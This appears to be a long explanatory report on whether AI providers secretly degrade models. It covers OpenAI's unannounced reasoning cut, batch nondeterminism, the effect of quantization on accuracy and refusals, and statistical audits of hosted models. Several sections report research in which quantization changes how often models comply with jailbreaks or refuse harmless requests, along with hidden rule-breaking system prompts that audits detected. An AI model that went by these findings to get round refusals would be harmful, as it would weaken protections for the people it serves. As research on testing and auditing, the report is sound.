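OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. In the days before, some users guessed that preparations for it had caused a series of problems with GPT-5.6. Others reported that the high effort setting had no effect on Sol in any version of the app. After the July change, it was reasonable to suspect that OpenAI had changed the setting again, but these users had not shown that it had.

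Astra disappointed some programmers, who were impressed by how long it could work on its own but found its code poor and its commands cryptic. One suspicion was that OpenAI's training had rewarded finishing long tasks and barely penalized bad code. If so, the problem was in the weights from release. No known serving bug or later cutback explains the complaints.

Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that the published figures did change. At 2:23 p.m. Eastern time, the post gave Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, as 4.2%. The figure was still there at 3:11 p.m., about ten minutes before OpenAI announced the final version on X. By 5:20 p.m., OpenAI had changed this figure and four others.

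A spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made the corrections so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performed. That is a good reason to correct them, but a customer who later measured Astra and got a slightly worse result could conclude very little, because it would be unclear which version of the post to compare it with and how much of the gap was noise.

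Willison (2026) noted on launch day that only a limited set of organizations had access to Astra at first, and that paying ChatGPT users were due to get it over the coming days. Most people therefore had no results of their own from September 3 to compare with later ones.

### Is a temporary cut nerfing?

OpenAI changed Sol deliberately and did not announce the change beforehand. If the change also made the answers worse, as seems likely, it counts as nerfing even without the usual motive of saving money, which was never essential to the definition. Sottiaux's denial is true if nerfing means a permanent cut or one meant to save money, but many of the people he was answering meant something broader.

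A short cut does less total damage than a long one, but raising the setting again did not undo the effects on some people who used Sol that week. A programmer who shipped a careless fix still has it. A company choosing between Sol and a competitor may have rejected Sol for good, and a researcher who tested Sol that week may have published a score for a model that nobody could use a week later.

More efficient serving can save money without making the answers worse. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes optimizations at every major layer of the company's systems, including serving. Reducing reasoning is different because the model does less of the work that the customer is paying for.

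The same article advertises that Sol, with max reasoning, beats Fable 5 on an index of programming tests at less than half the cost. OpenAI can't reasonably use the highest setting to sell the model and then treat that setting as an internal detail it may lower without notice.

Fable 5's hidden limit doesn't fit the definition as well. Anthropic had published the policy, so it was not secret in the way that OpenAI's change was, but users could not tell whether a particular answer was affected, which was what they needed to know. Anthropic wanted these answers to be worse, and was not trying to save resources or debug. Judged by intent, the limit was a clearer case of deliberate degradation than the lower effort setting in Claude Code, which Anthropic had announced and most users could reverse.

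Users can recognize a refusal, but the June safeguard's output passed for the model's best effort. That is a problem even if, as Anthropic might say, its April promise concerned declines in general quality, not safeguards against misuse. Every provider restricts some answers, and few people would call a refusal to help with a bioweapon "degradation".

### What a denial is worth afterwards

Most complaints about worse answers are not caused by a company secretly reducing a model's quality. For instance, GPT-5 seemed stupid on its first day because its router accidentally broke. A company that denies reducing quality is therefore often telling the truth, and users would do well to believe it, but they can do so only if the company would have admitted a real reduction.

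Suppose users think there is a 20% chance that a deliberate, undisclosed change caused a wave of complaints, and the company denies it. If they think a company that had made the change would deny it only one time in ten, the denial lowers their estimate to about 2%. Now suppose they have learned that companies also say "we didn't nerf it" when they have turned down a setting for a week. If they think a company that had made the change would deny it eight times in ten, the denial lowers their estimate only to about 17%, so even a true denial does little to persuade them.

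The hidden limit in Fable 5 had a similar effect on a smaller group. During the roughly two days the policy was in place, an AI developer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure could blame the prompt, the model, a serving fault or Anthropic's deliberate limit. Testing a single answer could not have ruled out the limit. If a real serving fault had occurred that week, these developers might not have reported it.

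A company can make its denials more useful by making them specific. A later leak or measurement could disprove "The reasoning settings have been the same since July 1", whereas "we did not nerf the model" is compatible with almost any change. Tibo (Thibault Sottiaux) did much better in October 2025, when his team's report on Codex included a list of checks with its denial of a large fault.

Companies sometimes have good reasons not to announce a change in advance. People who know that they are in an experiment may behave differently, and Anthropic was right that attackers probe the safeguards they can see. But attackers aren't a concern in a test of excess usage. OpenAI could have asked for volunteers, or lowered the setting for a small group and told them the dates afterwards, so that they knew which work to recheck.

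## Experiments on how serving settings alter a model's answers

Outsiders can rarely check what a company says about its own servers, but they can download the weights of an open model, run it with different settings and compare the answers. If they leave the weights alone, or change only their precision, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the way they ran the model.

### A thousand identical requests

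At a temperature of zero, a server always picks the most probable token, so identical requests should get identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) tested this by giving a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". These phrases mean nearly the same thing, but the model then had different text to continue.

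The differences begin with rounding. A chip keeps only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which total exactly 1,012. If it adds from left to right, each addition gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, so its final answer is 1,000. If it adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1,000 and 8 after rounding, and it rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010.

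The order in which the chip adds numbers can depend on how many requests are in the batch. When the batch is large, the software can give each of the GPU's many parallel cores a whole sum. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial results. In the example, a busy server might get 1,000 and a quiet one 1,010. Other users' requests therefore change how the chip does the arithmetic, although nothing in those requests leaks into the answer.

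Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size was the cause of the variation. Many engineers had thought the cause was that GPU cores finish, and therefore add their results, in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the variation in roughly this way. Thinking Machines Lab objected that a GPU returns exactly the same result when it multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times.

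Most providers' software probably lacks such kernels. Even if Anthropic's servers were identical in 2024, as Jason Clinton said, they could have given different answers to the same prompt.

The variation can also change whether an answer is right. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a popular serving program, and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 grade-school math problems (2.5%). They point out that batch-invariant kernels alone are not enough, because serving programs often use different kernels for large and small batches.

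### What identical answers cost

In Thinking Machines Lab's own test, a server took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers with standard software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. An improved kernel cut the 55 seconds to 42.

SGLang and vLLM now offer modes that are supposed to give the same answer in any batch, but these modes are slow. *BlockLock* (2026) reports that vLLM's mode more than doubles the waiting time, and Xin and colleagues found that the two programs' modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs a reproducible answer can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%. These slowdowns may be why engineers use the modes mostly for debugging and verification.

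The modes may not be fully reliable either. *Vosti* (2026) found that both could still give the same text different scores when the researchers changed the batch size, how the server split a long prompt, or how it used the cache. Xin and colleagues consider the modes batch-invariant, so the remaining differences may come from something other than batch size.

The slowdown from making answers reproducible is shrinking. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels but stop the program from switching between them according to the batch, which takes only 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time. A provider might accept that delay in its live service. An engineer who sent an old request again and got a different answer would then know that something in the system had changed.

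Rounding differences can also affect training. In reinforcement learning, serving software generates a model's answers, and separate training software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. The two programs often compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's training runs, the model's performance collapsed partway through. Performance stayed stable in runs where the company corrected for the mismatch statistically or made the two programs compute identical probabilities.

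### Precision and hardware

Yuan and colleagues tested how much hardware and batch size change a model's answers. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature zero in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and three batch sizes. They ran each setup in three number formats: bf16, FP16 and FP32. The first two are 16-bit formats, with FP16 slightly more precise than bf16, and FP32 is a much more precise 32-bit format.

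The table gives the standard deviation between setups, which measures how widely the results spread around their average. It covers a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, and an ordinary model of the same size. The test was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems.

| Format | Reasoning model: accuracy | Reasoning model: answer length | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: answer length |
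|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 9.2 points | 9,190 tokens | 1.7 points | 211 tokens |
| FP16 | 5.7 points | 5,990 tokens | 0 | 48 tokens |
| FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning models' answers vary more because they are longer, which gives a small error more chances to change a token, and because the two most likely tokens are often nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know".

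On a test of 30 problems, nine points is only about three problems. On a test of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only one point in bf16, although more than 90% of its answers differed in wording between setups. When the researchers used ordinary random sampling and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, the variation between setups fell to 0.4 points. The hardware therefore made single answers unpredictable, but no setup was much worse than the others on average.

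The differences in length are easier to misread. In these tests, a different GPU or a busier server was enough to make one answer much shorter than another. A user who sees such a change from one day to the next may conclude that the provider has lowered the reasoning effort.

Using FP32 throughout would prevent nearly all of this variation, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that it doubles memory use and computing time. They propose a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It is nearly as stable as full FP32 and needs 34% less memory.

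### Fewer bits, longer answers

Quantization lowers numerical precision. GPTQ and AWQ are two common methods that use sample text to decide how to round a model's weights. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) includes these averages for one reasoning model on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Precision | Accuracy | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 63.5% | 9,000 tokens |
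| 8 bits | 61.7% | 8,900 tokens |
| 4 bits (GPTQ) | 65.2% | 9,600 tokens |
| 4 bits (AWQ) | 62.2% | 9,300 tokens |
| 3 bits (GPTQ) | 56.0% | 11,000 tokens |
| 3 bits (AWQ) | 57.3% | 11,000 tokens |

The differences of about two points at 8 and 4 bits could easily be noise. At 3 bits, the model's reasoning was about 22% longer, but it still gave more wrong answers. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. It likewise found no loss of accuracy at 8 bits, or at 4 bits if only the weights were quantized, and greater risks below that. It did not find that quantized models wrote longer answers.

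Some newer models keep a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state, which engineers can also quantize. Quantizing it to 8 bits changed the typical answer length by at most about 5%, according to *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026). *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that with a crude 4-bit method, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote an average of 63,400 tokens on competition math problems, close to the limit of 65,536, and got almost none of them right.

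### Refusals in a crowded batch

A refusal depends partly on the scores of a few tokens, though users tend to take it as a sign of the provider's policy. If "Sorry" and "Sure" are almost tied as the first word of an answer, a rounding error can determine which one appears.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, independent researcher Sahil Kadadekar (2026) measured how often batch size changes a model's answers. Kadadekar first gave three small models the same prompts in batches of different sizes, at a temperature of zero. An automatic scorer found a change in 0.51% of the results on safety prompts and 0.14% on knowledge and reasoning questions. But when a reviewer read 63 of the changed answers, only 17 showed a real change in behavior. In many of the others, the model had refused both times but in different words. This correction lowered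 the overall rate to about 0.16%.

In a larger test of 15 models that used only automatic scoring, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Of the changes, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a separate experiment on mixed batches, 28 of 31 changes went toward compliance, so batching doesn't seem to make models consistently stricter or looser. Kadadekar also repeated 55 of the suspicious cases from the first test. The result changed in 22 of them with standard software and in none with batch-invariant kernels.

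At a rate of 0.16%, changing the batch size would alter about 1,600 decisions in a million such prompts. That is enough for users to regularly share screenshots of puzzling answers, but far too few to noticeably change a model's overall refusal rate.

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or reject, had even less effect. Kadadekar's *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) included a drafting model with extra training to prefer harmful answers. The final output was identical to that produced with a normal drafting model in all 4,006 comparisons, because the large model rejected every token it would not have chosen itself. Measures of refusal, bias and truthfulness changed by no more than three percentage points across the study, even when switching from FP16 to BF16 changed between 36% and 53% of the output. However, the truthfulness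 test had only 50 questions, and the results apply only to a temperature of zero.

### When quantization changes refusals

Quantization can have much larger effects. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 versions of six models with at most about 7 billion weights. Of the 11 versions that used AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits, seven refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 percentage points, while their scores for writing quality held steady or improved. The worst case was a Llama model with one billion weights. When an AI judge assessed the answers instead, the largest change was 57 points. But with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format from llama.cpp, the refusal rate measured by the judge changed by less than three points in all six models.

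Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, examined three models with 3 or 4 billion weights more closely and found that quantization can push refusals in either direction. In one test, Kaya wrote the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. In the other, the models received jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and could begin their answers as they liked. The figures are changes in how often a 4-bit model complied, compared with the 16-bit original:

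| Model | Answer already begun | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and −10.3 were statistically significant. The first may be an underestimate, because it comes from an AI judge that often missed harmful answers. The increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points).

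Of the 400 jailbreaks, the quantized Llama refused 54 that the unquantized model had answered, and answered 13 that the unquantized model had refused. This looks like an improvement in safety, but the quantized model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. A daily user could reasonably think that the model's maker had tightened the rules. Others, who saw it answer requests it used to refuse, would have the opposite impression.

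Kaya examined the rounding errors to find out why the two models moved in opposite directions. If quantization turns a weight of 0.37 into 0.40, the error is +0.03, and a whole model has billions of such errors. To test whether any disturbance of this size would make Llama stricter and Qwen looser, Kaya shuffled the errors among nearby weights or replaced them with random numbers of similar size. On average, these versions hardly differed from the originals. When Kaya reversed the sign of every error, so that 0.37 became 0.34, both models seemed to move the other way, though neither result was significant by itself. The direction therefore depends on the pattern of errors, which differs between quantization methods.

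Studies disagree even about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 percentage points less often after quantization with GPTQ, whereas Kaya found that a GPTQ version of the model complied with jailbreaks five points less often. The two researchers used different prompts and software, and either difference could explain the contradiction. They agree about Q4_K_M, another quantization format, which caused no significant shift in either of the two models Kaya tested with it.

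The usual checks can miss such changes. When Kaya applied only half of each rounding error to Llama, the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points. A provider that quantizes a model therefore needs to repeat its refusal tests on the quantized version, even if the model's general scores have not changed.

### Flips that cancel out

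An average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. When Kaya quantized Qwen2.5-3B to 8 bits, the verdict changed for about 54 of 562 harmful requests. Roughly 29 answers became harmful and 25 stopped being harmful, so the rate of harmful answers rose by less than a percentage point. None of the three models showed a significant change in this rate at 8 bits.

In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found the same pattern in answers about social groups. They quantized each of ten models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, in five ways and tested them on 13 sets of questions. Even where the average bias score did not change significantly, 13% to 14% of the answers flipped between biased and unbiased on two multiple-choice tests, and 21% flipped on a test with longer conversations. Answers the original model was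 uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

About 2% of the average scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Bias increased about as often as it decreased. Larger models were no more stable than small ones.

Averages also hid differences between groups. Biased answers about short people became 14.1 points less common in one quantized model, while biased answers about men became 18.6 points more common in another. A user who asked mainly about one group might see a clear shift that the overall score did not show.

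### From small open models to commercial chatbots

None of these experiments on refusals and bias compared different settings on a commercial chatbot. Kadadekar tested one model with 70 billion weights, but only with speculative decoding on, so its 84% refusal rate rules out only a severe failure. The largest model compared under different settings had 14 billion weights. Most of the experiments also set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness chatbots normally use in choosing words. That randomness alone may lead a chatbot to answer a borderline question once and refuse it the next time.

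Some settings of commercial services are public. Providers process requests in batches, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and calculates next-token probabilities in 16 bits. The 16-bit calculation contributed to the top-k problem of 2025. In small models, such differences changed at most a few refusals in a hundred and had no consistent direction. If the same holds for large models, differences between correctly working servers cannot explain a lasting change in how often a chatbot refuses.

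Quantization could explain a change in a chatbot's behavior, but the experiments do not show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google store the weights of their models. If a provider went from 16 bits to 8, the evidence suggests that its model's refusal rate would stay about the same, though some people would get a different answer to a question they had asked before. A move to 4 bits could raise or lower the rate by several percentage points, and by much more in a very small model. Providers can also train a model to work well at low precision, which might prevent such shifts, but Kaya did not test models trained this way.

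## Testing whether a fault lies in the serving or in the model

The researchers who quantized open models and varied their batch sizes knew what they had changed, but someone testing a live chatbot has to infer what changed from its answers alone. Since 2024, several groups have developed statistical tests for this purpose. Most compare the service with a trusted reference, a copy of the same model that the tester knows to be genuine and properly set up.

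### Comparing two sets of answers

A model that is working correctly words its answers differently each time, so one mismatch between the service and the reference isn't evidence of a fault. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin therefore compared sets of answers. They took the openings of 25 Wikipedia paragraphs and collected about ten continuations of each from both the model under test and the reference. They then compared pairs of continuations, counting the positions where both had the same token.

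If both sides run the same model, a mixed pair, with one continuation from each side, should match about as often as two continuations from the same side. Suppose that pairs from the same side agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, but mixed pairs agree at only 8. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the tester can randomly split all the continuations into two new sets, measure the gap between them, and repeat the process perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any of these gaps are as large as the original, the two models probably differ.

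Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered by quantization or by watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text so that someone can later recognize it as machine-written. The median detection rate was 77.4%. The test seldom detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent a service 100 questions from real users and needed only one answer to each. They also generated 100 reference answers to each question on their own copy of the model. They scored every answer by the average position of its tokens in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, then ranked the service's answer among the 100 reference answers to the same question. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so about ten of the 100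 should land in the tenth with the least likely tokens. If 25 do, the service is choosing unlikely tokens too often.

The questions look like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider would struggle to recognize the test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that cheats only some of the time by having a quantized model answer between none and all of the requests, then averaged the detection rate over that range. With 4-bit quantization, the average was between 39% and 64% for three models. With 8-bit quantization, it was 13% for one of them and 5% for the other two, which is no better than the test's false alarm rate. A hidden system prompt that encouraged the model to break its rules was much easier to detect, at 86% to 90%.

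Tests that compare text can also detect trivial differences. When Zhu and colleagues tried the older test on a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face, it reported a difference every time. Hugging Face was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

The main limit of both methods is that they need a trusted reference. Anyone can download an open model, but running a large one is expensive. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ventor-QTest* that the smallest recommended setup for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has 16 GPUs. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can normally run GPT or Claude on their own machines. A tester can use the official service as the reference when checking a reseller, but this doesn't help if the official service has the fault.

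### Comparing a service with its own past

A tester without a reference copy can still compare a service with itself over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logprobs of the most likely candidates. The logprobs fluctuate a little even when a service is working normally, because of rounding and batching, so the researchers compare averages. On live services, they sent one request an hour and compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24. They counted a shift as a change only if it was both large and far outside that service's usual fluctuation.

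To measure the method's sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning, in which the model learns from one example. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for a short algebra test and 0.670 for the test by Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking one service every hour for a year would cost 14 cents with logprobs, $146 with Gao's test and $332 with the algebra test.

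Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 live services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, roughly one per service every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect at least the weights to stay the same. They found none in the 19 services from OpenAI. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details.

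The method cannot normally tell new weights from new software. In one case, however, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, so the researchers suspect a superficial change in the step that converts tokens into text. The method also misses anything that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers stop sooner. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many hosts, returned logprobs.

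### Telling a different prompt from a different model

A host that adds its own system prompt changes the model's answers without changing its weights, which can easily make a test of wording give a false result. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran five open models with three different system messages and compared each with the same model without one. The test by Gao and colleagues wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons, and the one by Zhu and colleagues did so in 8. For three of the five models, a system message of a single space was enough to cause this error in the older test.

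Wang and colleagues' own method distinguishes models by which tools they choose. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars with different names, and asks it to schedule a meeting. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and changing the prompt seldom alters them. An audit sends 50 requests for each of 20 situations, or 1,000 in total. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. It gave no false alarms when nothing had changed, and one in the 15 comparisons with added system messages.

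Seven of nine live services passed the tool test as the advertised model, but each of those seven failed at least one of the text tests. Nobody outside the hosting companies knows what the services were running. A hidden prompt would explain some of the disagreements, since five of the nine services billed for more input tokens than they should have.

However, a test that is robust to small shifts in wording may also miss a mild serving fault. The tool test missed a cheaper model when that model answered only half of the requests, so it would have no chance of detecting a fault that affected only 1% of them.

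*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes another inexpensive test, for checking resellers that pass their customers' requests on to other companies' models. The tester asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a color, 50 times each. Suppose the genuine model says "blue" in 700 of 1,000 answers, "green" in 200 and something else in 100, while the reseller's 50 answers contain 25 blues, 20 greens and 5 others. If the reseller were serving the genuine model, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time, according to a standard chi-squared test. The method combines the results from all five questions into one verdict.

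For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5% of the time. The tester also needs 5,000 answers from the official service, which cost up to 96 cents but can be reused. If the official service itself came under suspicion a month later, the stored answers could also serve as a dated record of how it used to behave.

Harmless changes can trigger a rejection. When Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek's model but told it to answer directly, in lowercase or in a machine-readable format, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. A rejection therefore shows that something differs, but the tester still has to find out what. Wu and colleagues write of their own method that text alone cannot prove which component changed or whether anyone changed it on purpose.

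### One open model, many hosts

The best natural experiments come from open models, because many companies offer the same published weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 hosted copies of four Llama models at nine companies and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta published. Perplexity's copies failed every test. Its version of the smallest model differed from Meta's original about as much as another company's model would have. Its answers were also less varied than they should have been, which could be explained by either a lower temperature or different weights. All of Together AI's copies passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company, though the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

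A year later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It ran a set of competition math problems 32 times on each host and found surprising differences (Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*). According to Durner, in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, Amazon Bedrock's copy scored 6.3 points below the leading host's on a test of science questions. Bedrock's scores later rose. If Bedrock ran the published weights throughout, the improvement must have come from the serving or the settings.

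Moonshot AI has done the most to track such differences, after complaints that Kimi K2 handled tools badly at some hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether the call follows the required format. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025:

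| Host | Tool calls | Calls in the right format | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | (reference) |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

When Moonshot repeated the test on its own service, the results matched only about 84% of the time, so it accepts any score above 80%. The two measures detect different problems. At Together, the model called tools at the right times but often got the format wrong, which a host can prevent by restricting the tokens the model may choose. At Groq, the format was perfect but the model made different decisions, which suggests a problem with its input, its settings or the computation.

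vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how an engineer tracked down faults of this kind. With the published weights of Kimi K2 on the serving program vLLM, only 218 tool calls came out valid, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service. The engineer put together the full text of each prompt by hand and sent it to the program directly, bypassing the part that normally formats conversations. Most of the failures disappeared. The weights and the arithmetic were evidently fine, so the fault had to be in the formatting.

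vLLM was leaving out the marker that prompts the model to begin its reply. In some conversations, it also replaced an empty message with a fragment of computer code, which became part of the model's input. After the model had finished, vLLM discarded usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unusual form. Some of the repairs were to vLLM and others to a file that Moonshot distributes with the model. The faults came from combining code that was reasonable on each side.

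After the repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 tool calls were valid. In many of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that the request had not listed. This is a weakness of the model itself, but Moonshot's official service masks it by blocking the tokens for unlisted tools. Anyone comparing the host with that service would therefore wrongly blame the host for these errors.

Moonshot later widened its checks. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd test scores people had sent in came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature, and the company's own service now enforces the right ones. The newer checks include a math test with very long answers, because cache faults and quantization losses may not show up in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts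 it grades, but it has published most of the tests, so the hosts can check its results.

Some differences between hosts have nothing to do with the model's computation. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open models in late 2025 and found that hosts differed in speed, error messages and maximum text length, often more than in price. If a host cuts off the beginning of a long conversation, for example, the model will seem to have forgotten it.

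### Why rare faults escape evaluations

Evaluations miss many faults simply because they are too small. If a model's success rate falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of tasks that a tester must give to each version is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 applies to a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The formula gives about 2,900 tasks per version to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. Many popular evaluations have only a few hundred.

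A rare fault is much harder to detect. Suppose a fault cuts the success rate from 80% to 40%, but only on 1% of requests. The average falls to 79.6%, and the tester needs about 158,000 tasks per version to detect the drop. Yet people whose requests reach the faulty machines see the model fail 60% of the time.

A fault is much easier to detect when the tester knows which server handled each request. Distinguishing a success rate of 80% from one of 40% takes only about 20 tasks from each group. If a fault affects 1% of requests, a sample of about 2,000 would contain 20 affected ones. This is why OpenAI's Codex team linked users' feedback to the hardware that had run the model.

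Looking for a symptom also works better than measuring an average, but testers have to know the symptom first. If about 1% of answers were affected and each of those contained a stray Thai character, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Wu and colleagues designed their test for such faults. One measure is a service's average distance from the reference, and the other is based on the worst of 20 long runs. They tried the test on seven hosted versions of DeepSeek models. Neither measure was closely related to scores on a test of science questions. But for services whose worst runs were very bad, the success rate on programming tasks fell as the tasks required more work from the model.

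Seven services are too few to prove much, but the pattern makes sense. A science question usually takes one request, while a programming agent may send 100 requests for one task. If each request has an independent 1% chance of reaching a faulty server, about 63% of those tasks will hit the fault at least once. Evaluations often use short questions because they are cheap and easy to mark, but such questions are poorly suited to finding intermittent faults.

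### An order of diagnosis

Suppose a chatbot suddenly starts refusing harmless requests. It won't explain how to kill a stuck computer process or how to shoot a portrait in poor light. Users conclude that the company has tightened its rules.

A tester should start with the exact text of saved prompts, along with the earlier conversation, the settings, the model name and the date, and repeat the requests in new conversations. For example, a tester might have saved 200 harmless questions from a month ago, when the chatbot refused 4 of them. If it now refuses 23, the behavior has changed, because chance would produce such a rise less than once in a thousand attempts. If it refuses 5, complaints about refusals might have come from bad luck or from people asking different questions.

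The tester then sends the same questions through the developer API, without the app's system prompt. If the answers returned to normal, that would suggest the cause is in the product layer. According to Chauvin and colleagues, Grok users on the social network X received a modified system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. In the imagined case, the model refuses just as often through the API as in the app. This makes the app's prompt an unlikely cause, though it does not rule out a filter that covers both.

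The chatbot refuses only 4 of the 200 questions when tested through an outside cloud service that offers the same model. If that service has the same version of the weights, the weights cannot be the whole explanation. The tester has to check the version, because a cloud service may receive a new one days later.

Dates can narrow the search further, and session logs kept by users, like those from Claude Code in 2026, can help establish when a change began. Suppose the refusals jumped on a Tuesday, the company's release notes list no new model that week, and its engineers see that a new kernel went onto one type of chip that morning. The engineers should keep investigating, because a large provider changes many things every day and some of them will coincide with any complaint.

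The decisive test is to run the same weights on a setup known to work. Usually, only the company can do this with a closed model. The engineers find that the model refuses 2% of the questions with the old kernel and 21% with the new one. About half the requests go to the new kernel, which explains the overall rate of 11.5%. They should also try an older version of the weights on the new kernel. If the refusals appeared only with one combination of weights and software, the cause would be a mismatch like the one between Kimi K2 and vLLM. The rerun also has to resemble live traffic, because a bug like the one in Claude's top-k step may not appear on an idle test machine.

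These are the typical results for each cause:

| Cause | App | Plain interface | Another cloud service | Same weights on a good setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck or different questions | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| New prompt or filter in the app | More refusals | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Serving fault at the company | More refusals | More refusals | Normal | Normal |
| Retrained model | More refusals | More refusals | More refusals once it has the new weights | More refusals |

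An outsider can fill in the first three columns for a few dollars. The order matters mainly because the early steps are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

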